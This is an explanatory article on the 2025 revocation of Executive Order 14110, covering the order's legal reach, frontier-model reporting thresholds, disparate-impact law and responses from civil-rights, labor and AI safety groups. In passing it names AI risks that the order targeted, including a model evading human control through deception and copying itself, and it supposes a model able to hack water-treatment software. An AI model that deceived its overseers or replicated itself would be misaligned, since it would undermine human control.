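# Civil-rights and AI safety responses to the revocation of Executive Order 14110

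## What Executive Order 14110 did and how it was revoked

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The 36-page order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered subjects from biological weapons to tenant screening. It required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government on their training, security and test results. It also gave federal agencies a long list of tasks, many of them meant to keep automated systems from discriminating in hiring, housing, credit and public benefits.

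Civil-rights, labor and consumer groups feared that the revocation would remove federal protection against algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when the use of an automated system results in unlawful or unjustified worse treatment of a protected group. AI safety organizations, which worry mainly about catastrophic misuse of highly capable systems or loss of control over them, feared that the government would no longer know what the leading developers were building. The two sets of organizations were defending different parts of the order, and those parts differed in legal force.

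### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to the departments and agencies of the executive branch. Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a Congressional Research Service primer, that an order has the force of law only when it draws on a power the president already holds. That power comes either from Article II of the Constitution, which puts the president at the head of the executive branch, or from an act of Congress that delegates authority. According to the American Constitution Society (2025), a progressive legal organization, an order that created obligations or penalties outside those sources would be a legislative act that encroached on Congress. As head of the executive branch, Biden could therefore direct the Labor Department to write guidance on hiring software, but he needed a statute to demand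 information from a private company.

Under Section 13(c), a standard clause, the order also created no right that a person could enforce in court. A job applicant whom a screening program rejected because of race could not have sued under the order even while it was in force. The claim would rest on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against employment discrimination, which a president cannot repeal.

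An executive order by itself also has little effect on state law. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption, but this normally requires an act of Congress or a regulation authorized by one.

A president can freely cancel a predecessor's orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of President George H. W. Bush's April 1992 order requiring federal contractors to notify employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009. Congress can break such a cycle by writing an order's terms into a statute, as Richards notes it did with sanctions on Russia, but it never did so for Executive Order 14110.

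Revoking an executive order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. A regulation based on a statute stays in force until the agency changes it through the proper procedure, and guidance remains in place until an official withdraws it.

### The reporting demand

Section 4.2 of the order affected private companies most directly. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose reporting requirements under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry and collect information from it for national defense.

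The duties applied to any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and worked across many contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards against misuse. The more common term today is "frontier model", meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

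A company within the definition had to tell the government, on a continuing basis, about its current and planned training and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers. It had to report who held the model's weights (the parameters, which are enough to run a copy) and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries to find dangerous flaws, and describe what it had done to meet safety objectives. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, issued guidance on red-teaming, the company had to include results from any tests it had run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each had.

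It is hard to judge whether a model is dangerous before anyone has trained it. The order therefore set compute thresholds above which the duties applied, measured in operations (single arithmetic steps), until the Secretary of Commerce chose better criteria.

| What the duty covered | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
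| A computing cluster in a single data center | Theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, with network links above 100 gigabits per second |

A cluster at the threshold, running at full theoretical capacity, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the general threshold. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's capacity, and at 40 percent the same run would take about a month. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. Models of DNA or proteins are usually far smaller than general-purpose ones, so a single threshold would not have covered them.

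Section 4.2 required developers to provide information, but it did not require a license to train or release a model or empower officials to stop one. Shepardson (2025), in the Reuters report *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, described developers as having to share safety-test results before public release. The order itself requires information "on an ongoing basis" and sets no deadline tied to release. For government testing, the Biden administration relied on the AI Safety Institute, which it created inside the Commerce Department after the order, according to Frazier (2025) in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*.

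### Workers, civil rights and consumers

Sections 6 to 8 of the order directed agencies that already enforced labor, civil-rights and consumer statutes to work out how those statutes applied to AI and to publish their conclusions. They placed no new duty directly on employers, landlords or lenders.

The order gave the Secretary of Labor 180 days to publish best practices for employers on job displacement, surveillance and job quality. The secretary also had to issue guidance stating that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay for all hours worked. On civil rights, the order directed the Justice Department to convene the heads of the federal civil-rights offices to discuss algorithmic discrimination, and to report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole and predictive policing. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on nondiscrimination in AI-assisted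 hiring. The housing department had 180 days to explain how tenant-screening systems might violate the Fair Housing Act through their use of eviction and criminal records. Two other provisions aimed to let people appeal automated denials of public benefits, such as food assistance, to a human reviewer.

The order's wording was weaker for some of the most important regulators. Its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulatory agencies, which Congress has partly shielded from presidential control. The order therefore only "encouraged" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider requiring the firms they regulate to check lending models for bias. Section 8, on consumers, used the same verb for all independent regulators.

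The president could directly instruct federal agencies on their own use of AI. Section 10.1(b) directed the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for any agency use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. These included consulting the public, checking data quality, telling people that AI was in use, and offering human review and a remedy after an adverse decision. Agencies were also to assess and reduce "disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination".

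OMB responded with two memoranda. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, dates the memorandum on agencies' use of AI to March 2024 and the one on their purchases of AI to October 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, counted the March memorandum, M-24-10, among the order's most important results.

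### Disparate impact, developers and deployers

Disparate impact is the legal doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without proof of intent. It matters a great deal for software because a program that scores résumés may favor one group without ever receiving an applicant's race or sex, if it has learned from past hiring decisions or from data in which some groups of workers barely appear.

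Suppose 100 men and 80 women apply for a job, and a screening program passes 60 of the men (60 percent) and 36 of the women (45 percent). Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, officials generally treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's (45 ÷ 60), which is below the threshold. If the program had passed 39 women, the ratio would have been just over 81 percent.

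A low ratio does not decide the case, because it can arise by chance in small groups, and under Title VII an employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, says the question comes down to whether a screening device measures what the job requires. Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The four-fifths rule may be withdrawn, which would leave Title VII unchanged. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines containing the rule had gone to the White House for review.

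Usually one company, the developer, builds such a program, and another, the deployer, uses it on people. If a software firm sells a résumé scorer to a supermarket chain, the firm is the developer and the chain is the deployer. A company that builds a tool for its own hiring is both. The distinction matters because the developer knows how the system works, but often only the deployer can see whom it rejects.

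### From 20 to 23 January 2025

The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal the order as a hindrance to innovation, as Shepardson noted. Trump revoked it through the Trump administration's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), also known as Executive Order 14148. That document is mostly a list of rescinded orders and memoranda, in which Executive Order 14110 is item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Its opening statement of purpose criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate rules but does not mention AI. In the Federal Register's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump later put the total at 78 orders and memoranda.

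Two other orders on the list mattered to civil-rights groups. The civil-rights sections of the AI order relied on both Executive Order 14091, on racial equity, and Executive Order 14074, on policing. The same document directed two White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the listed orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate.

On the same day, Trump froze federal rulemaking. Under the Federal Register's *Regulatory Freeze Pending Review* (2025), agencies could not propose or issue a rule until an official appointed or designated by Trump approved it, and they had to withdraw unpublished rules they had already sent for publication. The memorandum's definition of "rule" includes proposed rules and guidance documents. New presidents routinely issue such freezes, according to Mondaq's *Taking Stock of the Trump Administration's Regulatory Freeze*. This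 one covered unfinished AI work, including a September 2024 Commerce Department proposal to turn the reporting requirement into a regulation.

The replacement, Executive Order 14179, followed on 23 January (Federal Register, 2025). Titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, it set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an action plan within 180 days. It also ordered a review of all actions taken under the old order, directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy, and gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda.

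Kumayama, Levi and Ridgway stressed in *AI: Broad Biden Order Is Withdrawn, but Replacement Policies Are Yet To Be Drafted*, a note for clients of the law firm Skadden, that the new order did not automatically repeal what agencies had already put in place.

### The two communities

The civil-rights side includes the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 national organizations, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, represents labor. Consumer Reports and the Electronic Privacy Information Center work on consumer protection and privacy. Most of these organizations are much older than the current AI industry, and they began working on AI because of decisions that affected individuals, such as a refused loan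 or a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match.

The AI safety organizations are younger and smaller. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Later that year, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. METR tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington.

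Some groups belong to both the civil-rights and AI safety communities. Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments, and later became one of the main sponsors of state legislation on frontier models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington digital-rights organization, works on hiring software and disability discrimination as well as the governance of the most advanced models.

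## The objections of civil-rights, labor and consumer groups

Civil-rights groups expected to lose much of the federal government's work on AI even before Trump took office. A week before the revocation, the ACLU of Massachusetts (2025) published copies of more than 250 federal documents and web pages on subjects such as algorithmic discrimination and biometric surveillance, warning that a new administration might not keep them available. The law firm Ogletree Deakins later noted that the EEOC's guidance on employers' use of AI was gone from the agency's website.

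### The first statements

Alondra Nelson, a fellow at the Center for American Progress (CAP), a progressive think tank, responded on the day of the revocation. As an official under Biden, Nelson had overseen the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 White House statement of principles. In *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, Nelson objected that the administration had repealed the order with "no thoughtful replacement". Nelson argued that this would leave the public unprotected from the harms of AI and therefore less able to enjoy its benefits.

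In *Trump Revokes Biden's EO on AI, Increasing Risk to Americans*, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the revocation a "giant handout" to Trump's friends in the technology industry. Nicole Gill runs Accountable Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. In a statement for the group (2025), Gill said the order had protected ordinary people from AI fraud, from discrimination in housing and criminal justice, and from unsafe tools in health care. "With this order gone, these protections disappear," Gill said. Gill and Nelson also objected to ending the reporting requirement for developers of frontier models.

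Gill's list overstated what the order had achieved, because on housing and criminal justice the order had only called for guidance and reports. Olga Akselrod and Cody Venzke, two lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), were more careful in the administration's first weeks, calling the Biden measures "fledgling" and "modest". They said the measures covered at least some of the government's own uses of AI and advised companies on how to comply with existing law. The Center for Democracy & Technology was calmer still, saying that most of the order's work was done.

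Several of these critics attributed the revocation to the influence of technology companies. Akselrod and Venzke pointed to the administration's appointments and to another new order, which told agencies to bring modern technology into federal hiring. They feared that agencies would adopt automated video interviews, chatbots and game-based tests, which vendors market heavily and which, in their view, often discriminate. Their examples show what the administration favored, but not whether technology companies persuaded it to revoke the order. The Republican platform had promised the repeal months earlier.

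The administration said the order held back innovation. A White House fact sheet of 23 January called its requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", as Ogletree Deakins reported. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) replied that there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had slowed the spread of AI, and extensive evidence that AI was already causing harm. EPIC was probably right that the order had not slowed the industry much. But the order had been in force for less than fifteen months and imposed direct duties on only a handful of companies, so its record is weak evidence of how much stricter rules would hold the industry back.

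### AI among the other losses of that week

Civil-rights organizations had to respond to dozens of actions within days, including the revocation, and most of them gave AI little space. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, devoted one paragraph to it in *The Leadership Conference Statement on January 6th Pardons and Executive Orders*. The rest of the statement dealt with the pardons for the 2021 attack on the Capitol, birthright citizenship, gender, diversity programs, misinformation and drug prices. Wiley called the revocation "an incredible mistake" and argued that the federal government, as one of the largest buyers of AI, should set the standard for every developer and deployer. Her next statement, *Trump Executive Order Attempts to Reverse Civil Rights and Drive Division*, concerned diversity programs and federal contracting and did not mention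 AI.

Other groups gave the revocation even less attention. The Legal Defense Fund's *LDF Condemns Trump's First Round of Executive Orders and Forecasts Legal Action* (2025), issued on 21 January, condemned the orders on voting, policing, citizenship, the death penalty, transgender people and the civil service, but did not mention the one on AI. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law gave the revocation one sentence in a review of Trump's first actions, saying that the country had lost progress toward safe and non-discriminatory use of AI by the federal government.

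No American union appears to have issued a statement on the revocation of the AI order. Lee Saunders, president of the public-employee union AFSCME, responded to Trump's first-day orders by defending civil servants' job security. The AFL-CIO's New York City council expressed alarm about that and about immigration in *Early Actions of Trump Administration Raise Serious Concerns for Workers and Families*. Unions had shown more interest when Biden signed the AI order in 2023. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, welcomed it, according to CFO Dive, and the president of the Communications Workers of America also issued a statement that day. Consumer Reports had applauded the order too, but neither it nor Upturn, a research group that studies technology and civil rights, seems to have responded publicly to the revocation.

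This silence does not prove that the groups thought AI unimportant. The Legal Defense Fund promised to fight Trump's orders in court, but the AI revocation took away no enforceable right, so it left little to sue over.

### The case for checking a tool before using it

The statements share an argument, which Akselrod and Venzke made at the greatest length. It has five steps:

1. Companies and government agencies already use automated tools to help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits, and who goes to jail.
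2. Some of these tools make serious mistakes or treat some groups worse than others.
3. The people affected often cannot tell that software played a part in the decision, or why it went against them.
4. Many of them will therefore never complain, so whoever uses such a tool should test it, tell people about it and assign someone to oversee it before relying on it.
5. The 2023 order had begun to bring this about, and the Trump administration ended it with little or nothing to take its place.

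Nobody in this dispute seriously contests the first step. The second step rests on research and litigation that are stronger on some points than on others. NBC Washington's report on a letter from consumer groups mentioned wrongful arrests after police used AI, car-insurance algorithms weighted against marginalized communities, and racial disparities in mortgage lending.

Mortgage lending shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of software. In 2021 Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner, reporters at The Markup, a technology news organization, analyzed more than two million conventional mortgage applications from 2019. Using a statistical model that controlled for 17 factors, including income, debt and loan size, they found that lenders were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white applicants, and 40 percent more likely to reject Latino applicants. Lenders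 objected that the public data did not include credit scores, which could account for part of the gap. The reporters also measured lenders' final decisions, in which software was only one influence, so their figures are good evidence of a disparity but weaker evidence that an algorithm caused it.

The best-known study of a criminal-justice tool examined COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, an investigative news organization, obtained the program's scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The program's developer answered that a given score corresponded to about the same chance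 of a new offense regardless of race.

Both findings can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A will be rearrested, and 20 of 100 in group B. A program labels 60 people in group A and 20 in group B as high risk, and 60 percent of the labels in each group are correct. It wrongly labels 24 of the 50 people in group A who are not rearrested, or 48 percent, and 8 of the 80 in group B, or 10 percent. A high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups, but among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are almost five times as likely to receive one.

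The example is relevant to the civil-rights groups' requests. Testing a program can reveal such a gap, but someone must still choose which kind of equality matters for the decision being made. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime because it depends partly on where the police look.

Wiley's example was Gene Lokken, who, in Wiley's account, was denied lifesaving care by UnitedHealthcare because of an algorithm. Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs sued the insurer's parent company in November 2023. They allege that the company stopped paying for nursing care that doctors considered necessary, relying on nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. They also allege that patients who appealed such denials won more than 90 percent of the time, but that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed. The company has denied using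 the program to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed much of the case but allowed claims for breach of contract to go forward.

Wiley presented as fact what the plaintiffs still had to prove. The lawsuit concerns a tool that the plaintiffs say was wrong, and does not allege worse treatment because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. It does support the third and fourth steps of the argument, because if almost nobody appeals but nearly everyone who does wins, a right to complain afterward corrects very few of the mistakes. Testing before use could catch such errors as well as discrimination, and the groups usually asked for protection against both together.

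### The government's own use of AI

The groups were most specific about the federal government's own use of AI. OMB was still revising M-24-10, its memorandum on the subject, and they hoped to influence the result.

On 30 January a coalition that included the Consumer Federation of America and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to White House officials, including Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. In the Consumer Federation of America's *Veterans & Consumer Groups Warn White House Against Reckless AI Rollback* (2025), the coalition warned that agencies might use untested software to decide who receives veterans' health care, who clears airport security and who gets retirement benefits. The coalition avoided the language of equity. According to NBC Washington, it said its concerns had nothing to do with "ideological bias", the phrase in Trump's order, and compared testing AI to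 testing aircraft. It also warned that spending on untested systems could lead to waste and fraud.

The ACLU and twelve other organizations, including EPIC, the Leadership Conference and the National Fair Housing Alliance, wrote to OMB director Russell Vought on 6 March. Their letter, *Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, and Memorandum M-24-10* (2025), asked OMB to keep the memorandum's public inventories of agencies' AI uses and its minimum practices for uses that affected people's rights or safety.

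The minimum practices applied to a long list of AI uses that OMB presumed to affect rights, including facial recognition and risk assessment in law enforcement, the surveillance of children at school, the screening of applicants for mortgages or apartments, and recommendations about child custody. Before using AI in any of these ways, an agency had to write an impact assessment that weighed the expected benefits against the risks, then test the system under conditions as close as possible to actual use and arrange an independent review. The agency was not to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks.

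Once the system was running, the agency had to keep monitoring it and stop using it as soon as practicable if the risks became unacceptable and could not be reduced enough. If the AI contributed to a decision against someone, such as a denial of benefits or a finding of fraud, the agency had to notify that person in time and explain how to appeal. Another provision covered opting out. These rules came much closer to what the groups wanted for everyone than the order's sections on private employers and landlords did.

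The signers argued that federal law required OMB to keep these protections. Their case was strong for the inventories, which the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to maintain, but weaker for the minimum practices. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance identifying best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects. It does not clearly require OMB to make agencies test each system in realistic conditions or abandon one that fails. The signers also reminded Vought of an order from Trump's first term that had directed agencies to use AI in ways that protected civil rights and privacy and had created the first framework for the inventories.

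When OMB issued the memorandum in March 2024, the ACLU called it an important step, "but only a step", because exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement seriously weakened it. Someone the police misidentified with facial recognition might therefore have gained less from it than someone applying for benefits.

OMB's revised guidance of April 2025 made the fifth step of the groups' argument less accurate than it had been in January. The ACLU said that the guidance would help make the government's AI trustworthy and accountable, but regretted that OMB had dropped the explicit requirement to notify people of adverse decisions. The Leadership Conference was more critical, as the title of Wildgen's *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind* indicates. The administration had replaced some of the rules for its own agencies, but had offered nothing similar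 to people whom a private employer, landlord or lender might reject.

### What labor stood to lose

Labor organizations shared the concern about biased hiring, but they also objected to practices that anti-discrimination law does not address. A warehouse can track every worker's movements and discipline anyone who falls behind a target set by software. This may not be discrimination if the warehouse treats all workers alike, but workers still object to the surveillance, the automated discipline and having had no say in either.

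Biden's order had addressed these objections directly. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, recalled in its review of Trump's replacement, *EO Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, that Biden's order said all workers needed "a seat at the table, including through collective bargaining". Biden's order also warned against using AI in ways that worsened jobs or encouraged undue surveillance.

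The Labor Department issued principles and best practices for employers under Executive Order 14110 in 2024. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the department advised employers to involve workers in adopting AI and to bargain with unions in good faith over its use. It also advised them not to let AI make significant employment decisions without "meaningful human oversight", and to check that their systems did not interfere with workers' wages, breaks, leave or disability accommodations. For example, a scheduling program might count a legally protected absence as poor attendance, and a supervisor who simply approved its recommendations would repeat the mistake.

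The principles were voluntary, so a worker could not sue an employer for ignoring them, although the laws on wages, leave and disability they referred to were binding. They were useful in practice because employers could see what the department expected and unions could cite a federal text in negotiations.

Two other agencies had addressed parts of the problem by interpreting existing statutes. In *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence*, written in or after July 2025, the Economic Policy Institute listed guidance from the National Labor Relations Board on surveillance that could interfere with workers' right to organize. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had explained how the Fair Credit Reporting Act limits the monitoring and scoring of workers. That law generally requires an employer that uses an outside company's report against someone to disclose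 the report and let the person dispute it. By the time of the institute's review, the administration had removed relevant documents from public websites and reversed many worker protections.

The National Employment Law Project, which advocates for low-wage workers, noted in its *Worker Policy Watch* that the Labor Department's guidance remained in place for the moment after the revocation, but read the revocation as a sign that the administration would no longer put equity and civil rights at the center of AI policy. Mintz still found the department's principles online on 12 February, under a notice that some of its news releases might no longer reflect current policy. The Guardian's *Trump's Rollback of AI Guardrails Leaves US Workers 'At Real Risk'*, published later in 2025, counted the department's directives among those the administration had removed.

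Josh Boxerman, who handles government affairs for the National Employment Law Project, told the Guardian that he worried more about the quality of jobs than about their disappearance. In his view, many workers were losing good jobs to worse ones, not to robots. He cited productivity pressure on Amazon warehouse workers, algorithmic management of ride-share drivers, and apps that undercut nurses' pay and conditions, but he gave no measure of how common the change is.

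Labor's two concerns overlap where monitoring affects some workers more than others. In 2023, according to the AFL-CIO, Shuler argued that automated monitoring could harm women, people of color and immigrants in particular. Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025) reported that the federation did not present a full program of its own, a set of principles for "worker-centered" AI, until October 2025.

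### Whether existing law was enough

The main reply to all these groups was that the revocation had not repealed any anti-discrimination statute. Capezza, Piercey and colleagues (2025), employment lawyers at Mintz, wrote in the *Employee Relations Law Journal* that Trump's order did not suspend existing federal, state or local laws.

Some observers thought companies still had good reason to be careful. Gerry Stegmaier, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, told Roll Call (*Trump reboots AI policy*, 2025) that companies would continue to face legal consequences for decisions made with AI, and that state governments would probably regulate more. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, expected private companies to keep checking their systems for bias even if the federal government made this less of a priority.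 Another lawyer, Aaron Tantleff, noted in the same article that companies operating in Europe also had to consider the European Union's AI Act.

The civil-rights groups did not deny that the statutes remained in force, but they questioned how well those laws would work without agencies willing to enforce them.

The National Employment Law Project answered that laws are "only as strong as our ability to make them real through robust enforcement". Its *Worker Policy Watch* recorded how quickly that ability was shrinking. A memo told lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division to take no new action to enforce civil-rights law. Trump named as acting chair of the EEOC Andrea Lucas, who announced that opposing diversity programs would be an agency priority. He also revoked Executive Order 11246, which for six decades had allowed the Labor Department to audit federal contractors for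 discrimination. These contractors employed about a fifth of American workers. The department had to stop even the cases it had already begun.

The audits mattered especially for automated hiring because they did not depend on a complaint. The imaginary program in the explanation of disparate impact passed 60 of 100 men and 36 of 80 women. Each of the 44 women it rejected knows only that she did not get an interview. To show a disparate impact, she needs the results for all 180 applicants, which the employer has. A government auditor could ask for those records at the outset, while she would usually have to sue and persuade a judge that her claim is plausible before a court could order the employer to hand them over.

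She can still sue on her own if the EEOC does not pursue her case, but Title VII requires her to file a charge with the agency first. Private plaintiffs continued to sue over algorithms after the revocation. In early 2025, for instance, Faegre Drinker reported a lawsuit that accused Meta of racial discrimination in how its algorithms distributed advertisements for higher education. Such cases are expensive, however, and somebody has to suspect discrimination before they can begin.

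The enforcement argument also places some of the blame on decisions other than the revocation. The freeze at the Justice Department, the change of leadership at the EEOC and the end of contractor audits would have weakened civil-rights enforcement even if Biden's AI order had stayed in place. The revocation added to the damage by ending the instructions that had pushed agencies to apply their powers to AI.

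In April 2025 Trump made discrimination harder to prove with an order against disparate impact itself, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. Without that doctrine, a rejected applicant would have to prove that someone had intended the program to discriminate. Dariely Rodriguez of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said that this order and others issued with it aimed "to destroy the foundation of civil rights protections in this country". Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the order could not remove it from the statute, but it could stop federal agencies from bringing such cases, which left them to private plaintiffs and the states. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights pointed out that Trump had also told the attorney general to look for ways to challenge the states' own disparate-impact laws.

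## The objections of AI safety organizations

AI safety organizations cared most about Section 4.2 of the order, which required developers of frontier models to report to the federal government. Their first statements were much milder than those of the civil-rights groups. Even close observers were unsure how much of the requirement had ever taken effect.

### The case for frontier reporting

Before a company releases a model, outsiders know very little about what it can do. The company's own staff may be surprised too, because abilities do not improve evenly or predictably from one model to the next. Suppose a developer discovers that a model still in testing can break into the software that controls water treatment plants. Utilities would need weeks or months to repair their systems, and they would have no reason to start until someone warned them. If the government learned of the problem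 only on the day of release, it would have lost the time before release when it could have warned them.

The Future of Life Institute made a version of this argument before the 2024 election. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, the institute's comments to the Commerce Department, Chaudhry (2024) welcomed compulsory reporting as "a promising first step". Chaudhry wrote that developments important to national defense could happen within days and that company researchers would probably notice them first. A company might also report whichever interpretation suited its business.

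Sixteen companies had also made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on measures such as independent security testing and information sharing. After the revocation, David Robusto of Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that it remained to be seen whether the companies would keep them.

The argument depends on officials understanding the reports and using them well. The order gave them some help with understanding by directing the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could assist with nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. It did less to help them respond. An official who read an alarming report could warn other agencies or urge the company to wait, but could not block the release.

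### What developers told the government

Developers reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that also administers export controls. The bureau could learn from their training plans which powerful models were coming and roughly when. Their descriptions of how they protected model weights helped it judge whether a foreign intelligence service could steal a model and run it without the developer's safeguards. Red-teaming results were the most direct evidence of what a model could do if misused.

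Until NIST issued its guidance, the testing requirement did not oblige a company to run any tests, so a developer that never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon had nothing to report on that subject.

Press and advocacy accounts from January 2025 differ on whether the duty was in force. An Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, described it as a key provision that was still in effect until the revocation. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, Robusto noted that the Commerce Department had proposed a rule but never finished it, and called the rule's requirements "theoretical".

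The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024, resolves most of the conflict. In it, the bureau said it had already sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced the plan at a Stanford event, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Three days after the survey went out, the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report, according to Norman-Diamond (2024) for Fox News.

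In the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), officials said that developers had responded with information about red-team results, large computing clusters and plans to train powerful models. The department did not name the companies or describe what they had reported. The bureau called the exercise "mandatory", although Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Mandatory Reporting Requirement for AI, Cloud Providers* (2024) called it a "pilot survey", which might suggest a voluntary trial.

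### The unfinished Commerce rule

The order called for information on an ongoing basis, but the survey collected it only once. Under the proposed rule, a company would have had to email the bureau every quarter, on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October, if it planned within six months to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a computing cluster above the threshold. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer, with seven days for any follow-up questions. A company that stopped such work would still have had to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters.

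The bureau also proposed raising the order's networking threshold for a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropping its requirement that the machines be in a single data center. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The Future of Life Institute thought the schedule was too slow. A company that discovered a dangerous ability in late May, after answering the spring's questions, might not have had to describe it until August. Chaudhry asked for a one-week deadline for reporting unexpected abilities and a confidential channel for employees to contact the bureau directly. The institute also wanted companies to submit raw test data, including odd results that testers often discard. An average score can hide the one attempt in a hundred in which a model gives workable instructions for a weapon. The institute also asked for information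 about the testers' expertise and conflicts of interest.

Some of Trump's supporters thought even the existing scrutiny was excessive. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had said in 2024 that he feared "onerous regulations" would hold the United States back while China moved ahead. The bureau estimated that its rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. It thought that at most 15 companies were over the thresholds. If all 15 had reported, each would have spent about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. The estimate may have been low, but even several times as much work would have been minor for companies able to afford such training runs.

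The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and Biden left office without issuing a final rule. The legal position on the day of the revocation was therefore mixed:

| Measure | What it required | Position on 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4.2 of the order | The Commerce Department had to obtain information from developers on an ongoing basis | In force until Trump revoked it |
| Survey of 26 January 2024 | Companies that received it had to answer | Complete enough for the department to describe what it had received |
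| Proposed rule of 11 September 2024 | Companies would have had to report every quarter | Never final, and then frozen |

The Associated Press correctly reported that the government had an instruction in effect to collect this information and had used it. Regular reporting had never begun, as Americans for Responsible Innovation said, though Robusto's account left out the survey. Trump's revocation ended the instruction and removed the main reason to finish the rule.

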